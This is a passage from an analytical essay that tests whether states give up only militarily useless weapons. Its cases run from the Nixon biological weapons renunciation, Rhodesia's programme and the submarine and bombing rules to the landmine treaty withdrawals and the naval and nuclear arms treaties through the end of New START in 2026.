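But low military value does not fully explain the decision. Governments keep many weapons of doubtful use, and $7 million a year was a trivial part of the American defence budget. The National Security Council staff wrote that the political costs of a full biological capability would be unacceptable and that no military advantage would offset them. Without the stigma, the government would have had much less reason to give up even a marginal weapon, though the weapon's low value made it easier to give up.

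A Senate investigation revealed in 1975 that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins in violation of Nixon's order. The agency had earlier stockpiled such agents for assassinations, which suggests that their value for secret killing differed from their value to an army.

### Two readings of the renunciation

On one reading, the United States gave up biological weapons because it had no use for them. Nuclear weapons were better for strategic use, gas acted faster on the battlefield, and renouncing biological weapons brought good publicity with almost no military loss. This fits the strong version of the claim if "real military value" means what a weapon adds beyond the alternatives available to the state deciding whether to give it up.

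*A Farewell to Germs* (Tucker, 2002) examines how the Nixon administration decided to renounce biological weapons and some of the unintended consequences. In *Issues in Science and Technology*, Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in biological and chemical weapons, considers another explanation for the decision plausible: American planners feared the weapons because they worked. A hostile poor country might acquire them as a cheap answer to the American nuclear arsenal. On this reading, Nixon could discourage other countries from trying by declaring that the weapons had little military use, although field trials had shown how many people they could kill. Tucker calls that message misleading.

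Meselson, the biochemist who compared gas with high explosive, has similarly argued that the richest country in the world should not pioneer a cheap method of mass killing that others can copy, because it can afford expensive weapons and is worse off if mass killing becomes cheap. Meselson knew Kissinger from Harvard and gave him studies during the review. Wampler describes these studies as showing the high risk and limited utility of biological weapons in the American arsenal, which sounds more like the first reading. This is consistent with Meselson's argument, because a weapon can be of limited use to the United States and still very useful to a country without nuclear weapons.

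The official documents support the first reading more directly. None of the interagency paper's three arguments against keeping a lethal capability is about poorer states copying the United States. Nobody raised that danger in the recorded discussion on 18 November either. If it influenced Nixon, it probably did so through private advice. The need to keep the weapons from others better explains why the United States wanted a treaty afterwards, since it could have scrapped its own stocks without one.

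If the second reading is right, it counts heavily against the strong version, because Washington would have helped to ban a weapon that it believed could kill on a huge scale and that other governments might reasonably want. Defending the strong version by saying that the weapon had no real value for the United States would turn a general claim about weapons into the great-power version, which is about what the strongest states need. The great-power version fits the second reading very well, because a nuclear power loses little from a ban that denies poorer states a cheap substitute for nuclear weapons.

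### The 1972 convention

In July 1969, four months before Nixon's announcement, Britain proposed a treaty that dealt with biological weapons separately from gas. Britain also had nuclear weapons, so its proposal fits the great-power version too. The Soviet Union at first wanted to ban both together. After it dropped its objection in 1971, negotiators finished the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention. Governments began signing it in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

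Members of the convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. They must also destroy any weapons they have, or convert them to peaceful uses. This goes much further than the Geneva Protocol, which banned only use. But the convention set up no inspectorate. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

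Kissinger had told Nixon that no one in the review wanted to accept the British draft as it stood, and that some feared it would weaken American opposition to other unverifiable proposals. Three years later the United States signed a treaty that had no routine inspections either. Governments do not usually rely on a rival's unchecked promise when a secret violation could make them lose a war. They did so here, which suggests that they thought the risk was small, either because the weapon mattered little to them or because they had other ways to deter an attack. The Chemical Weapons Convention does have inspectors, which also suggests that governments saw less risk in the biological treaty.

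The lack of verification also has a more practical explanation. Philip Farley, the deputy director of the American arms control agency, told the 1969 meeting that an inspection scheme was difficult to devise. Many facilities for vaccines and medical research could also serve a weapons programme. Even governments that cared a great deal about cheating might therefore have failed to agree on a workable system, though they could have refused to sign without one.

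In 2001 the administration of George W. Bush rejected a protocol that would have added monitoring to the convention. It doubted that anyone could verify compliance, and worried that monitoring would expose defensive research and companies' secrets. By then the American government took the biological threat seriously, so its refusal is poor evidence that it thought little was at stake.

The Soviet Union signed the convention, then secretly maintained a large offensive programme, so Wilson is wrong that the treaty has had "no violations". According to Wampler, an anthrax release at Sverdlovsk in 1979 was the deadliest accident in any biological weapons programme of the Cold War. President Boris Yeltsin ended the Soviet programme in 1992, according to Cross (2017) in *Long Ignored*. Some Soviet officials apparently never believed that the United States had disarmed, and Wampler thinks the revelations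 about the CIA's stock probably strengthened their motive to continue. Soviet leaders needed a substitute for nuclear weapons as little as the Americans did, yet they valued biological weapons enough to risk exposure. Two states with similar arsenals can evidently reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon. The American decision might be an exception to Royse's claim that no power gives up an effective weapon to its own disadvantage, but only if the Soviet programme gave Moscow an advantage that American nuclear weapons did not cancel.

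### Rhodesia

The white minority government of Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, broke away from Britain in 1965. By the mid-1970s it was fighting guerrillas who greatly outnumbered its forces. It had lost Portuguese support after the 1974 coup in Lisbon, and South African help had become unreliable. Its security services set up a chemical and biological weapons programme with few resources and a small, secretive staff. Cross, an American intelligence analyst and historian of the programme, thinks Rhodesia is probably the only state to have used biological weapons since the Second World War. This doesn't quite fit with his claim that South Africa developed and used biological agents for more than a decade after ratifying the convention.

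The guerrillas avoided battle and attacked civilian targets, so the Rhodesian army had trouble finding them. Poison and disease could reach them in their camps and among the villagers who supported them. Cross reports that, if Rhodesian sources are reliable, the programme at times caused more guerrilla casualties than conventional operations did. Covert poisoning may therefore have worked, though those sources had an interest in saying so. The comparison doesn't show how much the biological agents contributed, because it also includes casualties from chemical agents.

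The Rhodesian case resembles the exception that the National Security Council staff had allowed for in 1969. The guerrillas were unprepared and could not retaliate in kind, and the delay before the agents took effect mattered less in a long insurgency than it would in a tank battle. This made the agents' one-sided value much higher than it would have been between two nuclear powers. Mutual value was barely relevant, since the guerrillas had no similar weapon. Japan's army had used biological weapons in similar circumstances during the Second World War, against poorly protected Chinese soldiers and civilians.

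Fear of foreign opinion did not restrain the Rhodesians either. They were already under international sanctions, and Cross found no evidence that they discussed how the world would react. Britain, which still claimed the territory, was worried about its own liability, so in March 1975 it entered a reservation to the convention, saying that it could not answer for breaches in Rhodesia while the colony was outside its control. The Soviet Union, which was itself breaking the convention, protested against the reservation.

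Cross concludes that norms against these weapons are weakest when an isolated government is fighting insurgents for its survival, and that only a credible threat of military action is likely to stop such a government. His evidence is mostly about governments that used the weapons, so it can't show how many others considered them and held back. But it does show that American officials' finding that biological weapons had little value depended on who was using them and against whom.

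### Compliance and newer biology

In its compliance reports from 2021 to 2024, the U.S. State Department concluded that Russia and North Korea had offensive biological weapons programmes in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. Both countries deny it. The conclusions rest largely on secret intelligence, and there is no international inspectorate like the one for chemical weapons to confirm or reject them. If they are right, the convention has not removed biological weapons from every state that wants them, including Russia, one of the two largest nuclear powers. Most other members have no known programme, but without inspections it is hard to tell how many ever wanted one.

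The US Department of Defense warned in its 2023 Biodefense Posture Review that advances in biotechnology could widen the range of biological threats. A wider range of threats would not necessarily give the weapons more military value. US officials in 1969 objected that biological weapons were slow, unpredictable and dangerous to their users, and thought nuclear weapons made them redundant for strategic use. Newer science would undermine that judgement only if it weakened those objections, while better vaccines and faster detection would strengthen it. The nuclear objection would still apply to the United States and Russia whatever biologists discovered. It has never applied to states without nuclear weapons, so they would probably be more tempted if biological weapons became more useful.

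## Submarines, bombing and landmines: rules that states dropped

The delegates who banned gas shells and expanding bullets at The Hague in 1899 would not ban the submarine. States later agreed on rules for using submarines against merchant ships, then broke them in the Second World War. Their attempts to protect cities from bombers also failed in that war. In 1997 most governments accepted a complete ban on landmines designed to injure people, but five of Russia's neighbours have now left it because they want to have these mines again.

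In all three cases states kept or took back a weapon they thought useful, as the claim predicts. Scharre and Lamberth instead think the submarine and bombing rules failed because they allowed some uses of each weapon and forbade others, which made the rules hard to obey in war.

### A cheap defence for weak navies

Russia asked the 1899 conference to ban submarine torpedo boats, and *Aerial Bombardment* records the votes. Only Greece, Persia, Siam and Bulgaria supported the ban without conditions. Britain, Germany, Italy and Japan, all naval powers, would accept it if every other state did. Russia abstained on its own proposal, and nine states voted against it: Austria-Hungary, Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Spain, Turkey and the United States.

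The Dutch delegate said the conference could not forbid the submarine because it was a weapon for the weak. Austria-Hungary wanted submarines to defend its ports. France, whose fleet was much weaker than Britain's, also valued them for defence. The German delegate doubted that torpedo boats could threaten a whole fleet, so his government probably thought it would lose little from a ban.

Nobody at the conference foresaw what submarines would do in the next war. According to Scharre and Lamberth, many delegates thought that submarines' short range would confine them to coastal defence. But torpedoes had already proved effective in the American Civil War, in which Royse counts 27 Union vessels destroyed by Confederate torpedo boats, seven of them ironclads. Balloons had no such record as bombers, and the same delegates gave up balloon bombing for five years with hardly any debate. Both weapons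 were fairly new, so the delegates probably treated them differently largely because they valued them differently.

The great-power version correctly predicts which states were most willing to give up submarines, but not that the ban would fail. The strongest navies could not get a ban because weaker ones believed it would leave them defenceless. By the second Hague conference, in 1907, the strong navies were building submarines too. Royse reports that in 1907–8 Britain ordered 16, France 10 and the United States 8. Nobody proposed a ban in 1907, and the conference required only that torpedoes become harmless after missing their targets.

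### Attacks on merchant ships

The law of the sea let a warship fire on an enemy warship without warning, but protected merchant sailors. The attacker had to stop and search a merchant ship, and could sink it only in some circumstances, after getting the crew to safety. A submarine that followed these rules had to surface, where it lost its concealment and was so fragile that a merchant ship could ram it. It also had no room for the crew of a ship it sank.

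German submarines mostly obeyed the rules at the start of the First World War. In November 1914 Britain declared the whole North Sea a military area, in effect blockading Germany. Germany retaliated in February 1915 by declaring a war zone around the British Isles, where its submarines could sink merchant ships without warning. The United States proposed that both sides use submarines against merchant ships only to stop and search them. Germany agreed, but Britain refused, arguing in part that submarines could not follow the traditional rules.

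Britain had helped to make this true. According to Scharre and Lamberth, it began arming merchant ships in 1913 and assured other governments that the guns were purely defensive. But it instructed captains to open fire on a submarine that was obviously chasing them, even if the submarine had not yet done anything hostile.

In May 1915 a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people, 128 of them American. After American protests, Germany ordered its captains that August not to sink passenger ships without warning. For the next year and a half it alternated between attacks and restraint. In January 1917 it returned to unrestricted submarine warfare, hoping to break the stalemate, and the United States declared war in April.

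Fear of war with the United States kept Germany from using submarines freely for a while. Britain could hardly have deterred Germany by retaliating in kind, because the blockade had already driven most German merchant ships off the oceans and left British submarines few targets. Submarines were so much more useful to Germany than to Britain that Germany eventually risked war with the United States to use them freely.

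At the Washington conference of 1921–22, Britain proposed abolishing submarines. Arthur Balfour, the British delegate, said they had little value for defence and led inevitably to breaches of the laws of war. France insisted submarines were vital to its defence, and the other delegations supported France. An American proposal to share out submarine tonnage also failed, because France would not accept less than its rivals.

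The five powers at Washington agreed in a resolution that submarines could not in practice attack trade without breaking the rules that protected merchant crews, and they called for a ban on using them for this purpose. The resolution would have allowed states to try as a pirate anyone who broke the rules, even if he had acted under orders. It went into the same treaty as the ban on gas, and that treaty never came into force. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 and the London Protocol of 1936 returned to the older rule that submarines must warn merchant ships and protect their crews.

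On the day Britain declared war in September 1939, Hitler ordered German submarines to obey this rule. Britain again armed its merchant ships, and even an unarmed ship could now report a submarine's position to the navy by radio. Within weeks Germany allowed attacks without warning on clearly hostile ships, ships sailing without lights near Britain, and ships that used their radios when stopped. Scharre and Lamberth argue that such ships had in effect become combatants. As the war went on, every side abandoned the remaining limits.

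In the Pacific, the United States abandoned the rule at once. Hours after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US Navy ordered its forces to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare". The United States had gone to war in 1917 largely over unrestricted submarine warfare, and had accepted the rule against it in 1930. But Japan depended on ships for its oil and other raw materials, and there was no strong neutral left that might join the war on Japan's side. The US Navy had also watched the rule fail in the Atlantic for two years, so it may have stopped expecting anyone to follow it.

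### Bombing from 1899 to 1940

The powers gave up no useful weapon when they banned bombing from balloons in 1899. When Austria sent small balloons carrying bombs towards Venice in 1849, the wind blew them back over the Austrian lines, according to most accounts. Some delegates still made a moral case for the ban. The Dutch general den Beer Poortugael, who also opposed expanding bullets, spoke of "infernal machines which seem to fall from the sky".

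William Crozier, the American delegate, observed that the conference had restricted weapons that seemed needlessly cruel but had protected effective ones, even at the risk of more suffering. Royse reports that Crozier was also the chief opponent of a ban that might cover aeroplanes. At the time, the American government was paying Samuel Langley to build a flying machine that could carry a man. General Mounier of France likewise expected that better balloons might become a practical and lawful weapon, and wanted the ban to expire.

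Germany attacked the Belgian city of Liège from an airship in 1914. The raid did not break the Hague prohibitions, because the 1899 ban had lapsed and Germany had not accepted the 1907 renewal, although Scharre and Lamberth write that Germany attacked despite them. Germany later bombed Britain in 51 airship raids and 27 aeroplane raids. In total, air attacks on Britain killed about 1,400 people and did little military damage.

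Airmen nevertheless concluded that bombers could win wars. Giulio Douhet, an Italian strategist, predicted that bombed populations would rise up and force their governments to make peace. Hugh Trenchard, the head of the Royal Air Force, claimed that bombing did 20 times more damage to morale than to property, apparently without evidence. These beliefs were badly wrong, but they explain why governments valued bombers highly between the wars.

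The unratified air rules of 1923 prohibited bombing to terrorise civilians. Aircraft could attack only military targets, and only if they could do so without bombing civilians indiscriminately. But near the front, an air force could bomb a town if it reasonably presumed that the military forces there were important enough to justify the danger to civilians. In 1938 the League of Nations unanimously condemned the deliberate bombing of civilians, but its resolution allowed attacks on military targets in cities.

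When war broke out in September 1939, President Roosevelt asked the warring states not to bomb civilians or undefended cities, as long as their enemies did the same. Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany then bombed Warsaw heavily, arguing that the city was defended. Poland could not retaliate on any significant scale and managed only one air attack on Germany.

Germany was much more careful with Britain, which had a large bomber force. Hitler initially forbade air attacks even on British warships unless Britain attacked first. Britain bombed German ships but avoided targets on land. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,000 people in Rotterdam, and Allied newspapers reported 30,000 dead. Britain then began to bomb railways, oil plants and factories in German cities. Its crews aimed so badly that they were in effect bombing the cities themselves.

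German orders that summer still restricted attacks on Britain to military and industrial targets, and Hitler reserved any decision to launch "terror attacks" for himself. On the night of 24 August, several German bombers lost their way and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in response. Hitler publicly threatened to destroy British cities, and Germany began the Blitz, its campaign of night bombing. The Royal Air Force estimated that more than 20 German cities were at least 40% destroyed by the end of the war.

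Scharre and Lamberth conclude that each government attacked cities because it believed it was answering the other, not because it had suddenly decided that such attacks were in its interest. This account works for August 1940 but understates the role of military value before and after. The Royal Air Force had spent years preparing to attack enemy industry and morale. After France surrendered in June 1940, bombing was also one of the few ways Britain could still hurt Germany directly. An accident may have hastened the end of restraint.

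### Why a complete ban might last longer

Scharre and Lamberth base their explanation on the work of Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied how enemies can bargain without talking to each other. Enemies can more easily settle on a limit that is simple, conspicuous and "not a matter of degree". "No gas" is such a limit, whereas "no bombing of civilians" requires each side to judge whether a damaged street was near a military target and whether the pilot meant to hit the street.

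A complete ban also makes it easier for leaders to control their own forces. They can keep gas in guarded depots, but if they allow some bombing, thousands of airmen have bombs and must decide in the dark how to use them. Scharre and Lamberth therefore expect complete bans to outlast rules that permit some uses of a weapon. They suggest that states might have been able to control even submarines and bombers by banning them entirely.

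The best evidence for this is that Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities for years without dropping gas on them. Douhet had recommended using gas and explosives together, and civilians had much poorer protection than soldiers. The same governments, in the same war and with the same aircraft, broke the complicated rule on bombing but kept the simple rule against gas. Gas would plausibly have added little to the effect of explosives and firebombs, which would support the claim about military value, but this doesn't explain why restraint on explosives failed in the first place.

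But diplomats wrote complicated rules for submarines and aerial bombing because governments valued these weapons too much to accept simple rules. Britain proposed a complete ban on submarines in 1921, and France blocked the proposal because it wanted submarines. The continental powers would not renew the balloon ban once they had airships. If partial rules fail more often than complete bans, part of the reason may be that states reserve partial rules for their most useful weapons.

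"Impractical to obey" can also mean that obeying a rule would sacrifice a military advantage. A submarine could have complied with the rules by attacking only warships, a limit that Scharre and Lamberth themselves mention as possible. The Washington resolution would have established something close to it. Navies rejected that limit in practice because submarines were most valuable for sinking merchant ships. Bombing fits the design explanation better, since both governments tried for almost a year to limit it and their airmen could not hit what they aimed at.

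Simple bans have failed too, as the 1899 promise not to use gas shells did in the First World War.

### Landmines and cluster munitions

Landmines allow a better comparison because states tried partial rules before a complete ban. A 1980 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons, let armies use mines near towns only if the minefields were marked or close to a military target. Many armies ignored the protocol, and some laid mines to hurt civilians. By the mid-1990s, more than 110 million mines lay in 68 countries, according to Scharre and Lamberth.

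In 1995 only 14 states supported a ban, and the convention worked by consensus, so any member could block one. Canada, other small and middle powers, and a coalition of campaign groups took the negotiations elsewhere. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa. Members promise never to use, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten. In 2008, 94 countries signed a similar treaty against cluster munitions, whose unexploded bomblets injure civilians much as landmines do.

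The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties. Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian foreign minister who led the campaign for the landmine ban, recalled that President Clinton came close to signing it but met resistance from the Pentagon, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Ukraine and five other countries leaving Canada-led treaty that banned landmines* (2025). India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas, which all had hostile neighbours, also stayed out.

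The complete ban still achieved far more than the rules of 1980. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Annual casualties fell from about 25,000 in 1999 to 3,300 in 2013, according to Último Segundo's *A volta das minas terrestres* (2026).

The landmine and cluster munition treaties both combine a simple public rule with exceptions for weapons that members particularly valued. The landmine ban covers only mines that a person sets off, so armies may keep mines that explode under vehicles, even if these have devices that kill anyone who tries to remove them. Armies therefore lost less by giving up anti-personnel mines, because they could still block tanks. The definition of a cluster munition leaves out certain weapons with fewer than ten bomblets that each seek a single target. Australia secured this exception to keep an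 artillery shell that releases two anti-tank munitions.

### The withdrawals

In 2014, the year Russia seized Crimea, Ukraine and Finland suggested that they might leave the Mine Ban Treaty, but neither did so then. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, governments along Russia's border reconsidered their membership. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended withdrawal, saying that the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed more freedom to choose weapons. Finland followed. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* reports that the five became the first states ever to leave the treaty and that all cited the Russian threat.

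Withdrawal from the Ottawa Treaty takes effect six months after a state gives notice. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025 and Finland in January 2026. Poland left on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Lithuania had already become the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty, in March 2025.

Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, wants to be able to mine the eastern border quickly, Mediafax's *O armă interzisă de zeci de ani revine în Europa* reports. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines, and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Plans on this scale are better evidence than ministers' speeches that states think mines are valuable. The Finnish army says that if it has to use mines,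 it will map them precisely and plan their removal. These commitments are close to the 1980 rules, which many armies ignored in war.

Ukraine joined the treaty in 2005 but never finished destroying its stock. A state at war that withdraws remains bound until the conflict ends, so in July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. Roman Kostenko, secretary of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, argued that his country could not stay bound by conditions that did not restrict its enemy. TASS's *Kiev produces, uses prohibited mines in breach of its commitments* reports that the treaty's members decided that it does not permit suspension. Human Rights Watch, which helped to found the campaign for the ban, also considers Ukraine fully bound. It says that Ukraine has acquired, produced and used new mines, including types that drones can drop.

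In 1996, before the ban on anti-personnel mines, the International Committee of the Red Cross published *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?*, a study of their use in 26 conflicts since 1940. The study found that even large numbers of mines had usually had little or no effect on the outcome of a war. Border minefields were expensive and dangerous to maintain, and achieved little unless soldiers constantly watched them and could fire on anyone trying to cross.

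This evidence predates the treaty, so the ban can't have caused the low estimate. But the Red Cross was campaigning for a ban, and the study's test is demanding. A minefield that slows an attack for a few hours may be worth having even if it does not decide the war. Ukraine's foreign ministry says Russia has gained an "asymmetric advantage" from its mass use of mines, Global Rift reports. Ukraine has an interest in saying so, but it has also made mines during a war in which it has many other uses for its explosives and drones.

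Most members have stayed. The treaty had 162 parties in November 2026, only two fewer than before the withdrawals, because Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga had joined. Lebanon joined during an armed conflict, after arguing for years that its security situation prevented it from joining, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). Norway has stayed, although it also borders Russia and belongs to NATO. Its border with Russia is short and remote, so it may have less use for mines than Finland does. Many other members have no neighbour likely to invade them, so they give up little by staying.

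### Leaving a clear rule

The five withdrawals count against a simple form of the design explanation. The rule was clear, and the states that left had no difficulty obeying it, since they had already destroyed their mines. They left because they came to see the danger as greater and therefore mines as more valuable, as the tendency version predicts.

The completeness of the landmine ban may still have affected how states left it. Poland and Finland had to hold public debates, give formal notice and wait six months before they could start rearming. In submarine warfare, by contrast, governments could loosen their orders one exception at a time, and no treaty marked the point at which it became unrestricted. Scharre and Lamberth also think that destroying stocks in peacetime makes restraint easier in war. That effect may be limited, because Ukrainian companies and volunteers can now make mines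 with 3D printers.

The great-power version does not explain the origin of the landmine ban, which small and middle powers wrote without the strongest states. It better explains what the strongest states did next. The United States promised in 2014 not to use anti-personnel mines outside the Korean peninsula, which suggests the treaty influenced it for a time. But it authorised the transfer of mines to Ukraine in 2024, and the next year the Trump administration reversed the earlier limits, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*. Russia never joined the treaty and has used mines on a huge scale.

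Finland comes closest to a counterexample to Royse's claim that no power has voluntarily given up an effective weapon to its own disadvantage. It joined the mine ban treaty in 2012 and destroyed its mines, although Russia, its most likely invader, kept its own. Whether this disproves Royse's claim depends on how useful mines are. If they are as useful as the Finnish government now believes, Finland chose to be weaker against Russia for more than a decade. The Red Cross argues that they achieve little, in which case Finland gave up almost nothing and the claim holds.

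## Battleships, missiles and nuclear weapons: limits on weapons of high value

The Washington conference of 1921–22 could not agree to ban submarines, but it limited battleships, which its members valued far more. Half a century later the United States and the Soviet Union began to limit their nuclear forces, and in 1987 they agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles. These weapons had clear military value, so they are the hardest cases for the strong version of the claim. However, no country that has nuclear weapons today has accepted a ban on them, and the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

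### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1921, admirals measured sea power mainly by capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Japan had kept building them after the First World War. According to *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022), a history published by the US Navy, President Wilson had proposed adding more than 50 first-line vessels to the American fleet, which would have made it stronger than Britain's.

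The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* set a total tonnage for each navy and listed the ships it could keep (UK Foreign Office, 1924).

| | Capital ships kept at first | Limit for capital ships (tons) | Limit for aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
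| Italy | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The American, British and Japanese limits were in the ratio 5:5:3. With a few exceptions, nobody could start a new capital ship for ten years, and no new one could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Each country had six months after the treaty took effect to make its surplus ships unfit for war by removing their guns, ammunition and other equipment, then another year to sink them, break them up or convert them into targets. The three largest navies scrapped 71 ships between them, according to StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties*, which describes the ships as obsolete. But the US Navy also sank the unfinished battleship *Washington*, launched only five months before the treaty, and all three navies abandoned ships they had planned to build.

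Money was the main motive. France and Italy had war damage to repair, the United States was in a deep recession, and American voters wanted lower military spending. Britain worried about competing with Japan and the United States, whose economies had suffered less in the war. Japan also had economic troubles. Its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw a military benefit as well. If Japan accepted limits, the Americans would have to reduce the fleet that threatened Japanese interests in the Pacific, as the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains. Katō was judging mutual value, because he compared a limit on both sides with a race between them.

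The negotiators did not conclude that battleships were obsolete, though a defender of the strong version could say that aircraft were about to make them so. They knew about this danger, as shown by their decision to let navies rebuild old ships to protect them against air and submarine attack. In the 1930s Italy built battleships that exceeded the treaty limits, and France responded with large ones of its own.

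The powers had other ways to compete. They had filled most of their battleship quotas but had hardly any carriers, so the treaty encouraged them to turn unfinished hulls into carriers. The United States converted the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan the *Akagi* and *Kaga*. The treaty also limited the size of cruisers but not their number. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to settle how many each navy could have, and the London treaty of 1930 set those limits.

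Japan had bitterly opposed its lower ratio and the rule against new fortifications on most Pacific islands. Naval officers who wanted equality with Britain and the United States gained influence, and in 1934, after invading Manchuria, Japan gave notice that it would leave the system. After the Washington limits expired at the end of 1936, Japan laid down two 25,000-ton carriers designed without regard to them.

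The treaty therefore limited the building of a highly valued weapon for about 14 years. But it does not clearly contradict Royse's claim that no power voluntarily curbs an effective weapon to its own disadvantage. Japan accepted a smaller fleet than the United States, but without the treaty the Americans could have outbuilt Japan by a wider margin. The United States gave up the chance to have the world's strongest navy, but its voters did not want to pay for one.

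### The Baruch Plan

The next attempt to control a weapon of this importance went much further than a ratio. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier and President Truman's delegate, proposed that the United Nations control atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mines to reactors. It would inspect all countries, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. The United States would dispose of its bombs only after these controls were working.

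The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which states would ban and destroy atomic weapons before discussing inspection, and it insisted on keeping the veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

Each government's plan would have left the other exposed for a time. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to stop work on a bomb and admit inspectors while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. Neither government would take this risk with a weapon that might decide a war. Both later accepted a biological weapons ban with no inspectors, and this contrast supports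 the tendency version of the claim.

The Baruch Plan's failure has other explanations. By late 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other on nearly everything, and Stalin would probably have resisted foreign inspectors whatever they inspected. Historians also disagree about how serious either side's offer was. Price and Tannenwald write that Truman's administration put considerable energy into the plan, which is some evidence that it was willing to consider giving up the bomb on its own terms.

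### Missile defences

By the late 1960s both superpowers could destroy each other's cities, and both were working on interceptors to shoot down incoming warheads. Such a defence can look threatening, because a side that could destroy most of the enemy's missiles on the ground and intercept the rest might attack without fear of retaliation. The enemy would then have reason to build more missiles, or to fire them early in a crisis before it lost them. A working defence is therefore very valuable to a side that alone has one, but both sides may be worse off if both build one.

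The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two defended sites each, with 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The United States built one to protect missile silos in North Dakota and closed it in 1976, within months of completing it.

The closure suggests that the Americans did not value that system very highly. An attacker could add warheads more cheaply than a defender could add interceptors, and in 1969 the Senate had come within one vote of blocking the programme. President Nixon thus gave up defences that Congress might not have paid for, and in return the Soviet Union limited its own. The journal article *The Purposes of Arms Control* uses the treaty to show that one agreement can satisfy people who want disarmament, people who want a stable balance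 and people who want an advantage over the enemy.

In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the treaty, and it left the following June. He wanted defences against countries such as North Korea, which might have a few missiles. A small attack is much easier to stop than a Russian one. Russia was also much weaker than the Soviet Union had been. The limit ended after American leaders came to see more value in missile defence and less danger in Russia's response, as the tendency version predicts.

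### The missiles destroyed after 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a harder case for realists, because both sides had already deployed the weapons. In the 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach any capital in Western Europe. From 1983 the United States stationed Pershing II ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles in allied countries, despite mass protests.

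The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors from each country watched the other destroy its missiles and visited its bases at short notice. They also kept a continuous watch outside one missile factory in each country for 13 years.

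Some soldiers thought the missiles were worth keeping. Before the treaty was signed, General Bernard Rogers, NATO's supreme commander until mid-1987, publicly opposed giving them up because he thought it would weaken deterrence in Europe.

The Soviet Union may well have gained from the exchange, even though it gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, which looks like the disadvantage that Royse thought no power would accept. Its SS-20s in Europe threatened America's allies but could not reach the United States. In return for them, it secured the removal of Pershing IIs that could hit Soviet territory from West Germany within minutes. Western Europeans gained too, since they were the SS-20's targets.

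Both countries could still cover many of the same targets with missiles on submarines and aircraft, or with longer-range missiles based at home. *The Purposes of Arms Control* points out that the treaty covered only the land-based missiles of two countries. The value over replacement of the banned missiles was therefore lower than one might assume from the number destroyed.

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned. Russia denied it. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019, and American officials also complained that China, which was not a party, had built many missiles of this kind. Russia said it would not deploy such missiles unless the United States did so first, but in August 2025 it said it no longer felt bound by this promise.

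### The end of New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It was the last in a series of agreements that began in 1972, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports. On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026).

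New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than 50 years. President Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump turned this down and called for a new treaty that included China. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, as saying that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026". He also objected that the treaty left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons.

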